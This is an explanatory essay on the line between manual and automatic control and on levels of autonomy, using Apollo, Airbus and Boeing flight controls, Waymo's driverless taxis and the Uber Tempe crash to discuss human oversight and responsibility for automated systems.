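If the commander tilts the lander by 20 degrees to move sideways, the thrust has to rise by about 6%, then fall again when the lander comes upright. The lander also gets lighter as it burns fuel. A commander steering around boulders changes the tilt constantly, and in P67 would also have had to keep correcting the throttle. Simulations showed that this was too much work, and NASA dropped the option before Apollo 11 flew.

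Even under "all manual" control, the commander did not control everything directly. The *Guidance System Operations Plan* for the lander's software lists a change to ensure that the autopilot's attitude hold worked in both P66 and P67. The lander also had a "direct" setting, which fired the thrusters for as long as the commander held the controller over, but nobody used it to land.

At about 700 feet, Armstrong put the autopilot into attitude hold and lowered the nose to fly past a crater surrounded by boulders the size of cars. At 400 feet, he clicked the descent switch to start program P66. He then chose where to go and how fast to descend, while the computer worked out the thrust. Ragsdale thinks Apollo 11 would probably have crashed in P65, the automatic landing program, because the computer's estimate of the lander's position was wrong by about four miles.

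In both cases, manual inputs passed through automatic loops. The word "usually" in the premise is still necessary because an Airbus pilot moves the elevators directly just before landing, and Apollo had a "direct" setting.

### Targets that people chose

The Airbus autopilot and sidestick both send commands to the same flight computers, as Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) explains. The autopilot follows a route, heading or altitude that the crew entered and can change.

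Apollo's automatic programs also let the crew make changes. In P64 the computer controlled attitude and thrust, but the commander could move the landing target by tilting the hand controller. The same controller tilted the lander itself in P66, so someone who saw only the commander's hand on the stick could not have told which kind of landing it was. The computer also could not start an engine burn by itself. Hugh Blair-Smith, an engineer who worked on it, told Microsoft's developer magazine that "no significant action can be taken without an overt command from the crew".

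These examples show that people can keep a lot of control in an automatic mode, but not that the mode is partly manual. Somebody chose the target of every machine, including a thermostat, so if choosing a target were enough to make control manual, no machine would be automatic.

People on board can change headings, routes and landing sites, but they cannot change many of the limits built into the software. An Airbus pilot in normal law cannot raise the bank limit above 67 degrees. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) gives another example from a report for the Air Line Pilots Association, a US pilots' union. An airline had limited the engines on its Airbus A319s to 22,000 pounds of thrust each, though they were certified for 23,500. The pilots could not use the extra 1,500 pounds even in an emergency. People set both limits, but long before the flight.

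### Cases that fall on neither side

The Apollo landings do not fit a two-way division between manual and automatic control, and the engineers used three labels for three programs. P66 alone could be classed as either. *LM Descent to Moon Part 6 Programming* describes it as automatically cancelling the lander's horizontal movement, which a pilot cannot do by eye when blowing dust hides the ground. But in Ragsdale's account, the commander controlled this movement by tilting the lander. Ragsdale also says that NASA later removed P65 from the computer, so P66 had probably taken over some of its work by then.

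Computers put Apollo 11 into orbit, flew it to the Moon and guided it into lunar orbit. But Mindell writes that NASA presented the landing to the public as the victory of a skilled human operator over fallible automation.

Soviet engineers used the word "manual" even more loosely. Their L1 spacecraft, intended for a flight around the Moon, had an automatic control system that the cosmonauts could not intervene in and a separate manual one. The manual system included a computing device that let the cosmonauts choose from a fixed set of programs. An Airbus pilot would consider this closer to using an autopilot than to flying by hand.

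The historian Slava Gerovitch, in NASA's *Human and Robotic Exploration* (2006), notes that controllers on the ground were also involved, and therefore rejects the idea of a "simple binary choice of automatic versus human control". Airbus similarly describes winching people from the sea into its helicopters as "neither hands-off automatic flight phases, nor pure manual piloting phases".

But a two-way division can be useful without covering every case, as "day" and "night" are even though dusk is neither. Manual and automatic control also have clear cases. A crew watching the autopilot in cruise is using automatic control, and the pilot of a simple glider with cables to its control surfaces is flying manually. If all the difficult cases lay between these two, people could keep both words and accept some vagueness.

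### Removing the automation one layer at a time

One way to find out is to imagine taking the automation away. Suppose an Airbus A330 is following its stored route with the autopilot and automatic thrust on. The table removes one layer at a time, using SKYbrary's account of what happens as the computers fail:

| Layer removed | What the pilot now has to do | What is still automatic |
| --- | --- | --- |
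| Stored route | Choose headings, altitudes and speeds | Flying to them |
| Autopilot | Steer with the sidestick | Load factor, roll rate, trim, limits and thrust |
| Automatic thrust | Set engine power | Load factor, roll rate, trim and limits |
| Normal law | Stay within limits the computers no longer enforce | Load factor, trim and some limits |
| Alternate law | Judge how far to move the surfaces, and trim the aircraft | Moving each surface to the position the pilot sets |
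| Flight computers | Keep the aircraft level with the trim wheel and rudder pedals | Hydraulic power for those surfaces |

There are at least three reasonable definitions of when flying becomes manual. Pilots would say it becomes manual when the autopilot disconnects. An engineer might say it becomes manual only when alternate law is also lost, because until then a computer still uses feedback to control load factor. A purist might require a direct mechanical link between the pilot's hand and the control surface, as in a light aircraft with control cables, which the table does not include.

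Even a light aircraft partly regulates its own speed. If it speeds up, the shape and balance of the airframe tend to raise the nose, which slows it down again. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes how the Boeing 777 uses a software control loop to produce the same behaviour. When the speed rises above a reference value, the computers raise the nose until the speed returns to that value. The pilot's trim switches, which used to move the tail, now change the reference speed.

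Day and night differ only in the amount of light, but the layers of automation on an airliner do different jobs, so the comparison with dusk fails. A pilot does not have to switch the layers off in a fixed order. One pilot can steer by hand while the computer sets the thrust, and another can do the reverse. There is no good way to say which of them is flying more manually.

Removing automation does not always give the pilot more control, either. In the bottom row of the table, the pilot flies without flight computers but can do little more than keep the aircraft level until the computers restart. In Apollo, by contrast, automation increased the crew's control. Mindell told MIT News that Apollo's designers used the computer "not to push people out, but to give them true control over the landing". He placed the result near the middle of the ten-level scale of automation.

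### Classifying one loop at a time

A supporter of the distinction between manual and automatic control can accept all this and still argue for applying the distinction to individual control loops. A loop is manual if a person compares the measured value with the target and acts on the difference, and automatic if a machine does. By this test, Jason's depth hold was automatic, because a computer on the ship closed the loop, even though a pilot was steering the vehicle. On Apollo, thrust control was automatic and the choice of descent rate was manual.

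According to Ragsdale, Space Shuttle pilots could control pitch while the computer handled roll and yaw, or the other way round. Roll and yaw had to have the same setting because each affects the other in the air. Even in the manual setting, the pilot's commands went through the computer, as on the lunar lander, so "manual" meant that the pilot was giving the commands.

This answer preserves most of the distinction, but it doesn't work for every loop. The 777's computers calculate rudder movements that steady the tail and oppose gusts, and the rudder follows the sum of these and the pilot's pedal commands. Haptic steering wheels present the same difficulty because the driver and the motor both apply force to the same wheel.

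A more practical objection is that the aviation industry needs the term "manual flying". Airlines have to train pilots to steer without the autopilot, regulators have to decide how an aircraft should handle when flown that way, and investigators have to establish who was steering before a crash. SKYbrary itself uses "manual flight" to mean flight with the autopilot off. The term is fine as shorthand, and replacing it would cause more confusion than it removed.

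The shorthand "manual" can hide important differences, however. In Casner's study, Boeing 747 pilots abandoned landings with the autopilot off in two set-ups, one with the automatic throttle on and one with it off. They missed far more of their assigned speeds when it was on. A training record that described both exercises only as "manual" would not show this difference.

In an accident report, the term "manual control" can be accurate but leave out what made the aircraft so hard to fly. MCAS on the 737 MAX acted only when the autopilot was off, and Air France 447 lost its stall protection at the same time as its autopilot.

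The timing of a switch between automatic and manual control also matters. On the Shuttle's third flight, the automatic system flew the approach down to about 125 feet before the crew took over, and the nose then began to swing severely up and down as the pilot tried to correct it. The pilot was steering manually at touchdown, as on the other flights, but had much less time to get used to the controls.

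### Airbus and Boeing limits

Critics of the distinction suggest specifying which function is being controlled, at what moment, and who has final authority, instead of calling control manual or automatic. On Apollo 11, for example, Armstrong controlled attitude and descent rate from about 400 feet, while the computer controlled thrust. Final authority is easy to overlook because it matters only when the pilot's commands conflict with the computer's.

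Airbus and Boeing differ on whether the pilot or the automation should have final authority. Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed in normal law. Boeing uses soft limits on the 777. If the pilot tries to bank too steeply, a motor makes the control wheel harder to turn, but the pilot can overcome the resistance. Bartley calls Boeing's approach "envelope protection" and the alternative "envelope limiting". The 777 also has a switch that disconnects its main flight computers, and Rogers notes that Airbus pilots have no comparable way to switch straight to direct control. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* quotes Boeing's principle that the pilot is "the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane".

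Rogers, an A320 captain, wanted pilots to be able to override the limits. US regulations make the pilot in command the final authority, and designers cannot foresee everything. In 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and skimmed over the water. Too little weight came onto the wheels for the computers to register a landing, so they blocked reverse thrust and the other systems that would have slowed the aircraft. The designers had meant to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air by mistake. By the time the computers released these systems, there was not enough runway left.

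Pilots may also need to exceed a structural limit on purpose. Aviation Today (1999) reports that a Boeing pilot about to hit a mountain can pull more than 2.5 g. Rogers admitted that this might damage the aircraft but said that hitting terrain would damage it more.

The flight tests in Rogers's own report give hard limits more support than this suggests. Test pilots practised escaping from terrain in an A330-200 and a 777-300. In the Airbus they could pull the stick fully back at once, because the computers would stop the aircraft from stalling or overloading its structure. They reached the required climb sooner in the Airbus, with more consistent results. Airbus already recommended this technique, but no US airline flying its aircraft had adopted it, because none thought it prudent.

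Rogers's team still preferred soft limits, which they called a subjective judgement based on the possibility of situations the designers had not foreseen. Their preference is not unreasonable, since tests of a planned manoeuvre cannot show what happens in an unplanned one. But a pilot who has a few seconds to avoid a mountain is more likely to gain from a quick, full pull than from the little extra performance available beyond the limit.

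Airbus reports 89% fewer accidents from loss of control in the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. This is weak evidence on whether hard limits are safer than soft ones, because those aircraft are also newer in other ways and Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among the types that have such protection. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety measure for new aircraft designs, allows either kind of limit.

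Rogers also mentioned a compromise that keeps the hard limits but adds a switch that lets the pilot cancel them. The F-16 fighter moved in this direction when its designers added a manual override for a kind of deep stall they had not predicted, in which the flight computers left the pilot too little control to escape. An airliner with such a switch would keep the advantage that the Airbus showed in the tests and let the crew cancel the limits if a sensor or the software were wrong. A frightened crew could also cancel them when they were right, so the designers would need to test for that as carefully as they test the escape from terrain.

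Both aircraft would count as manually flown throughout these tests, although the pilot had final authority in one and the computers had it in the other. Authority can also change during a flight. If enough equipment fails, an Airbus goes into direct law, which gives the pilot full authority over the control surfaces. The pilot then has to fly without any of the limits while also dealing with the failures.

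## Whether the person and the machine are separate agents

Specifying who controls each function, instead of calling control manual or automatic, still treats the pilot and the computer as two parties with separate jobs. Engineers have designed systems this way since at least 1951, when a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts compared what people and machines do best. In this method, called function allocation, a designer splits the work into functions and gives each one to whichever party does it better. Designers who use it often assume that a machine can take over one function without changing the rest of the work. Many researchers now reject this assumption, and some argue that the person and the machine form a single system.

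### Fitts's list

Fitts and nine co-authors were advising on the future of air traffic control. In paraphrase, their list runs:

| People do better | Machines do better |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
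| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Much of the left-hand column is out of date. Any laptop stores more than a person can remember, and driverless taxis recognize patterns well enough to carry passengers through San Francisco. The 1951 report warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do.

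De Winter and Dodou (2014) defend the Fitts list as a theory of how engineers behave. In this theory, engineers automate a function when a machine does it faster, more precisely or more cheaply than a person, and otherwise leave it to the person. This holds even when a particular skill moves from one column of the list to the other. But the theory doesn't predict what happens to the person after a function is automated.

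The rest of the 1951 report did discuss this, 32 years before Bainbridge's paper. It advised great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down, and warned that pilots might lose skills they left to the autopilot. By 1962 Fitts had changed his mind about the list and called it "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### The substitution myth

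Critics of function allocation say its weak point is the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can replace a person at a task "without otherwise affecting the operation of the system". *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes this wording from earlier researchers. The critics object that somebody then has to tell the machine what to do, keep track of what it is doing, and fit their own work around it. These new tasks need different knowledge, allow new mistakes, and often come when the person is already busy.

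An accident near Strasbourg on the evening of 20 January 1992 shows how this can happen. An Air Inter Airbus A320 was coming in to land. Once the crew had entered a number, the autopilot monitored the descent and adjusted the nose and engines, as a pilot would when flying by hand. But the meaning of the number depended on the autopilot's mode. In one mode, "3.3" meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while in the other, "33" meant a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. Investigators could not prove what had happened, but thought the crew had most likely wanted to set the angle and left the autopilot in the mode for the rate.

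At 150 knots an aircraft covers about 15,200 feet per minute, so a 3.3-degree descent loses

15,200 × tan(3.3°) ≈ 880 feet per minute

The A320 descended at nearly four times that rate and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

A designer who compared how well a pilot and an autopilot hold a descent would have been right to choose the autopilot. But that comparison omits the job of checking the autopilot's mode, which did not exist until the same knob had a different meaning in each of two modes. Airbus later changed the display to show the descent rate in four digits.

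The Strasbourg case shows that automation can create work, but not that it creates as much as it removes. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) go further in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, writing that operators have new things to do instead of fewer. This is wrong as a general rule, because workload fell as the degree of automation rose in the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined.

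Bradshaw and colleagues offer a better version, which they call the law of stretched systems. When a tool saves time, the organisation uses that time to demand more or faster work. For example, a drone pilot who gets a better autopilot will probably also get more drones. The law is compatible with Onnasch's result because experimenters, unlike employers, keep the task the same.

De Winter and Dodou also object, with some justification, that engineers cannot use theories about people and machines complementing each other to decide whether to automate a particular function. For example, someone still had to decide whether the A320's autopilot should hold the descent. Fitts's question is a reasonable starting point, as long as the designer then looks for the tasks that the answer creates.

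### Mindell's three myths

Mindell's book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) blames three myths for the way people misunderstand robots.

The myth of linear progress is that technology moves from direct human involvement to remote presence and then to full autonomy. Oceanographers use the crewed Alvin, the cabled Jason and the autonomous Sentry side by side rather than moving from one to the next. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than NASA's mainly because Soviet computers were less advanced.

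The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs "one for one". Mindell argues that automation usually makes a task more complex, and often increases the workload or shifts it to someone else.

The myth of full autonomy is that robots can operate "entirely on their own". To resist it, Mindell suggests asking of any robot where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when. Timing matters because programmers and designers make their decisions before the machine sets out. The machine applies those decisions later, when the people who made them are no longer there, as happened with Perseverance's tilt limit and with the A320 at Warsaw.

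Mindell's claim holds for rules that somebody wrote down, but it is harder to apply to software that learned from examples. Anthropic's engineers chose how to train the model that drew Perseverance's route for 8 December 2025, but nobody at the company decided where the rover should turn. The engineers' decisions explain the route in roughly the way a driving instructor's lessons explain where a former pupil drives.

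### Three different claims

Mindell's publisher says that *Our Robots, Ourselves* argues against stark lines between human and not human. People who say this kind of thing may mean any of three claims:

- People are causally involved, somewhere, in whatever a machine does.
- How well the work goes depends on person and machine together, so nobody can predict it by studying each alone.
- Human agents and machine agents do not really differ.

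People are always causally involved in what a machine does, because somebody built it. This is as true of a thermostat as of a crewed submarine, so a designer learns nothing about either from it.

The claim about joint performance is more substantive, and experiments support it. In the complacency experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, for example, people caught four-fifths of the malfunctions the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only a third when its reliability was constant. If the automation misses 12.5% of malfunctions, the pair will miss 2.5% of all malfunctions in the first case and more than 8% in the second. How well a person monitors therefore depends partly on the machine, and a list that rates each party separately leaves this out.

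The effect can also be reversed, or be small. A survey vehicle with no link to its ship performs the same however alert the crew are. The degree to which performance is joint varies, and designers have to measure it for each system.

People and machines must be two separate parties to depend on each other, and they remain different kinds of things. Bradshaw and colleagues, who strongly support the joint view, still call them "two disparate kinds of entities". The French sociologist Bruno Latour described people and objects in the same terms, as actors in a single network, but he did so to trace how things get done. An object can affect what a person does, as a seat belt affects a driver, without being anything like a person.

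In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguished people from machines by ability. They wrote that people had much richer knowledge of the world and reasoned more flexibly, and they expected this to last for the foreseeable future. The gap has since narrowed more than they expected. For example, a general-purpose model has planned drives on Mars. Because differences in ability keep shrinking, responsibility is a better basis for the distinction, as the recent history of driverless cars helps to show.

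### Driverless cars as a test

In 2015, Google was developing a car with no steering wheel. MIT News reported Mindell's prediction that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind, because they would have to identify every nearby object correctly and have perfectly updated maps, and because people would not want to hand over driving to "a big, opaque corporation". Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that driverless vehicles would find niches in places such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, and that there was no evidence that removing human judgement would make driving safer.

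Google's project became Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By November 2026, Waymo was running commercial robotaxis in 15 US cities or metropolitan areas and giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Its fleet has 4,488 cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), so each car gives about 16 rides a day.

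Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the latest result, 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles. That implies about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers (841 / 0.82) and about 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a 95% reduction, which implies that it had about three.

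These are the company's own figures, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The data cover only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. At a US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three in the distance Waymo covered.

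Mindell could also object that the average driver is the wrong comparison, because he was recommending a driver with good automation and the average includes people in old cars with none. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re addressed this in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, many of which had features such as automatic braking. Newer equipment closed very little of the gap. Some of those drivers were no doubt distracted or drunk, but any design that depends on a driver has to work with such drivers too.

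### The people behind the cars

Waymo still employs remote workers to help its cars. According to the company's 2024 description, a car that cannot interpret a situation, such as cones across its lane, sends a worker a question and its camera views. The worker can answer or suggest a path but cannot steer, and the car's software remains in control. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time. The fleet then had about 3,000 cars, or about 43 per worker on duty.

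In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 junctions where the lights were out, but some sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The outage shows the weakness of fan-out calculations, which assume that machines need help at different times. It is also good evidence for the claim about joint performance, because a shortage of staff made the cars drive worse.

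Waymo has had more serious trouble on freeways. It started offering freeway rides in late 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars drove past closure signs into roadworks, and resumed in July with new software. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo said the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It then recalled its whole fleet over problems with closed freeway lanes and cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

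The three cars at Burlingame run the same software, so they probably all made the same mistake, whereas three careless drivers would each have made their own. This lasting difference between people and machines matters for safety because a weakness that would affect one driver in a thousand can affect a whole fleet. However, one update can also fix it in every car.

Mindell's prediction still holds if success is measured by the number of vehicles, because cars with a driver and some automation far outnumber Waymo's 4,488. But Mindell also expected driverless vehicles to stay in niches, saw no evidence that they would be safer, and thought people would be uncomfortable with them. On city streets, all three views now look wrong. The freeway suspension shows that his worry about unforeseen situations was reasonable, but it does not make his prediction right.

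Waymo's cars are not fully autonomous in Mindell's sense because they rely on remote staff, which fits his statement that advanced vehicles have a driver or pilot somewhere in the network. However, nobody at Waymo watches one car continuously or can brake for it in an emergency. If one person answering questions for 43 cars counts as keeping the human in the loop, Mindell's claim is so broad that almost no taxi service could have disproved it.

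### Why cars differ from submersibles

Mindell based the prediction on what he called "40 years' worth of examples" from the sea, the air and space. In each field, people had promised full automation and then kept a human closely involved. The examples are real, but this work differs from driving a taxi in ways that affect whether people stay involved.

A taxi driver's pay is a large part of the cost of every ride, while a pilot's is a small part of the cost of sending Jason to the seafloor. The purpose of the work also differs, since scientists in Jason's van decide what to do next based on what they have just seen, whereas a taxi passenger gives an address. Waymo's cars also meet the same kinds of junction millions of times, so engineers can find and fix most faults, while Perseverance has driven only about 45 kilometres in total.

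Airliners fly large numbers of routine trips but still have pilots, because an aircraft in trouble cannot stop. A driverless taxi that cannot handle a situation on a city street can usually stop, though this annoys the drivers behind it. Freeways fall in between, because a car stopped in a fast lane is a danger.

The argument from aircraft, submersibles and spacecraft therefore applies where people have to keep choosing the goal, or where a machine has no safe way to stop and wait. Mindell presented it as a general lesson about automation, but Waymo is a large counterexample.

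### Who answers for the machine

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. California has since created a notice that police can issue to the company. The notice came into use in the same year as wider rules on driverless vehicles, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the most significant update since 2018.

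Bradshaw and colleagues write that only people are held responsible for consequences and decide how much authority to give a machine. This is nearly right as a description of current practice, though "people" has to include companies. California's freeway ban, for example, was an order to Waymo, not to the three cars.

The main reason to distinguish between the person and the machine is to establish who is responsible for an accident. An investigator may correctly explain an accident by the way a crew and a computer interacted, but a joint system cannot pay compensation, lose a licence or be ashamed. If nobody separates the parties within it, the victims may have no one to hold responsible.

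Treating the person and the machine as separate agents also makes it easy to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. An operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The pilots of Air France 447 are one of Elish's examples.

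A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a clearer case. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not account for pedestrians outside crossings. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB listed her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

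Vasquez neglected the job, but Uber had designed it, and it required watching for hours for a rare failure, which people are known to do badly.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers a way to divide responsibility in such cases. It sets two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires a person to operate the system directly. The tracking condition is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

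Uber's car failed the tracking condition, because a person in the road is an overwhelming reason to brake and the software did not respond in time. Tracing the crash back leads partly to Vasquez, who knew that the car could fail, and at least as strongly to the managers who removed the second operator, since they knew more about the system and had far more power to change it.

Waymo's freeway driving also failed on tracking, because the cars drove past cones and closure signs that protect the people working behind them. Tracing is easier here than it was for Uber, because the company knew about this weakness after the incidents in May and decided in July that the new software was good enough for the cars to return to freeways.

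The conditions also help in cases involving remote staff. In January 2024 a remote worker told a Waymo car to go through a red light, and a moped rider fell, apparently while reacting to the car. The worker made a mistake, but engineers had built a car that would run a red light on one person's instruction.

The tracking condition is vague because it does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the machine must respond to them. For example, a passenger late for a flight and a road worker behind traffic cones want different things from the same car. The tracing condition has a loophole, since a company could satisfy it by appointing an employee to understand the system and take the blame for it. To close the loophole, responsibility has to depend on how much power each person had to prevent the harm. Someone who could have changed the software or the staffing months earlier should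 usually bear more responsibility than someone who had a few seconds to look up.

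## What autonomy means and whether it comes in levels

Anyone trying to decide who could have prevented an accident will soon ask how autonomous the machine was, and manufacturers and regulators often answer with a number. SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Waymo's taxis are at level 4, which means they do all the driving within set limits and need nobody on board to take over. Many researchers who study how people work with machines think such numbers leave out more than they convey, partly because "autonomous" has two meanings.

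### Automation and autonomy

Automating a function means having hardware and software perform it instead of a person. In *Enough Fluff* (2022), William Kaliardos of the FAA treats this as a yes-or-no matter. For example, either a machine sets the engine thrust or a person does. He wants engineers to distinguish "automate" from "autonomous", because whether something is autonomous depends much more on opinion. Lifts used to need attendants and now choose the order of their stops, but hardly anyone calls them autonomous.

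The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, uses the word more broadly. Its *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, and notes that engineers first applied the term to the spinning-ball governor that regulated steam engines. This usage is consistent, but it leaves "autonomous" meaning little more than "automatic".

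Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish the two everyday senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a task without help, as when French speakers call someone who can live alone *autonome*. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control during the task, as in an "autonomous region". Neither implies the other. A learner who drives well but has to obey an instructor is self-sufficient but not self-directed, while a toddler who has wandered off in a supermarket is self-directed but not self-sufficient.

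Bradshaw and colleagues draw these as the two axes of a diagram and name the trouble that designers can expect in each corner:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | People may not understand the machine |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

A machine in the burden corner can do little and is allowed to do little, so the operator does nearly everything. Black's students worked with such a machine when they moved a remote arm under a 3.5-second delay. Over-trust means giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Boeing's original MCAS software is an example, because it could repeatedly push an airliner's nose down while relying on a single sensor. Under-reliance means holding back a machine that could do the job.

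Designers usually want to increase a machine's ability and freedom together. Even when a machine has both, people need to know what it is doing and what it will do next. Autoland had both when it landed the King Air near Denver, but air traffic controllers misunderstood what was happening on board.

### A thermostat, a rover and an underwater vehicle

A thermostat is in the top right corner of the diagram because it keeps a room at the right temperature without help or supervision. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that it can do this only because its task is so narrow, and that a household thermostat would be useless as an outdoor sensor in an Antarctic winter. Its place on the diagram therefore depends on the job as well as the device. Its owner seldom wonders what such a simple device is doing, so the problem with machines in that corner must grow with their complexity.

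Bradshaw and colleagues give the early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. A large team directed them in detail because NASA did not fully trust their abilities and a mistake would have been very costly. These reasons only partly explain why Spirit and Opportunity rarely steered themselves. They were also slow at it, which moves them somewhat to the left, toward lower ability. Perseverance's tilt limit is a clearer example, because when engineers raised it, they gave the rover more freedom to use an ability it already had.

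Sentry, the cable-free survey vehicle from Woods Hole, is harder to place. It needs no pilot on a routine survey, which puts it high on both axes, although people choose the area and plan the route. If its main sensor fails during a dive, its self-sufficiency drops immediately but its freedom stays the same, so it moves left into the over-trust corner. The team on the ship can reduce its freedom to match over an acoustic link, but a vehicle without a link would stay in that corner until the end of the dive.

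The diagram has no units, so nobody can measure how far a vehicle is from a corner. It is still useful for diagnosis, because over-trust and under-reliance need opposite remedies.

### What the 1978 scale left in and later versions left out

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale ranks automation along a single dimension, from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person. Sheridan explains in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they proposed it to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and never meant it to guide design.

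The original table also had columns for what the human does and what the computer does. At level 5, for example, the computer selects an action and the human approves it. Matthew Johnson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the popular ten-line version had dropped these columns. Without them, the table looks like a ranking of computers rather than a list of ten ways for a human and a computer to make one decision.

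Critics often object that levels describe the machine and ignore the work that people and machines do together. The objection is fair for the ten-line version but less so for the original, though even that covers only a single decision. The SAE levels also leave out this joint work. If Waymo halved its remote staff, its cars would still be at level 4, but they would wait much longer for answers in a power cut like the one in San Francisco.

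### Six functions on one approach

A mission consists of many functions, and each can shift between person and machine independently of the others. The Defense Science Board therefore concluded that a system can be at several levels of autonomy at once.

An Airbus in normal law is 30 miles from the airport, following a stored arrival route with the autopilot and automatic thrust on. A few minutes later, the controller assigns a different runway. The crew fly the headings the controller gives them and choose their own rate of descent. One pilot steers by hand, following the flight director, and leaves the automatic thrust on. Changes like this are routine. One airline told an FAA working group that only one flight in ten went as the crew had first entered it in the flight management computer.

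The table gives each of six functions a level on the ten-level scale:

| Function | On the stored route | After the runway change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working out the route | 5: the computer flies the route the crew approved | 1: the crew follow the controller's headings |
| Planning the descent | 5: the computer flies the descent the crew approved | 1: the crew choose the rate |
| Steering | 7: the autopilot acts and the displays show it | 4: the flight director suggests, the pilot steers |
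| Setting the thrust | 7: automatic | 7: automatic |
| Lowering the flaps and wheels | 1: by hand | 1: by hand |
| Preventing a stall | 10: the pilot cannot overrule the limit | 10: no change |

No single number describes either moment. The average on the stored route is 35 / 6, or about 5.8. The nearest level is 6, at which the computer gives the person a limited time to veto its decision, but no function on board is working that way. After the runway change the average is 24 / 6 = 4, which describes only the steering. Averaging is dubious anyway, because it assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. The highest and lowest levels are 10 and 1 both times, so they don't show that control of three functions has shifted between the person and the computer.

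Some of these ratings are debatable. Another engineer might give the automatic thrust a 5 because a pilot approved it by switching it on. The scale describes discrete decisions and fits poorly when a machine makes small corrections many times a second.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote an FAA working group's finding that several airlines had begun with rigid definitions of cockpit automation levels. After using them in training and in service, the airlines decided that the definitions relied on "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". They rewrote their policies to let crews choose whichever combination of autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust suited the situation. At one airline, the crews who coped best with changes from air traffic controllers were those who stepped in and used a variety of modes.

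### Ranks in a doubtful order

A scale of levels also has to rank them, and Bradshaw and colleagues argue that it is often unclear which of two arrangements is higher. On the ten-level scale, for example, the computer does the same work at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in what it reports to the person. If a designer makes a silent level 9 machine report every action, it drops to level 7. It then ranks as less automated, even though it does everything it did before and keeps its supervisor better informed.

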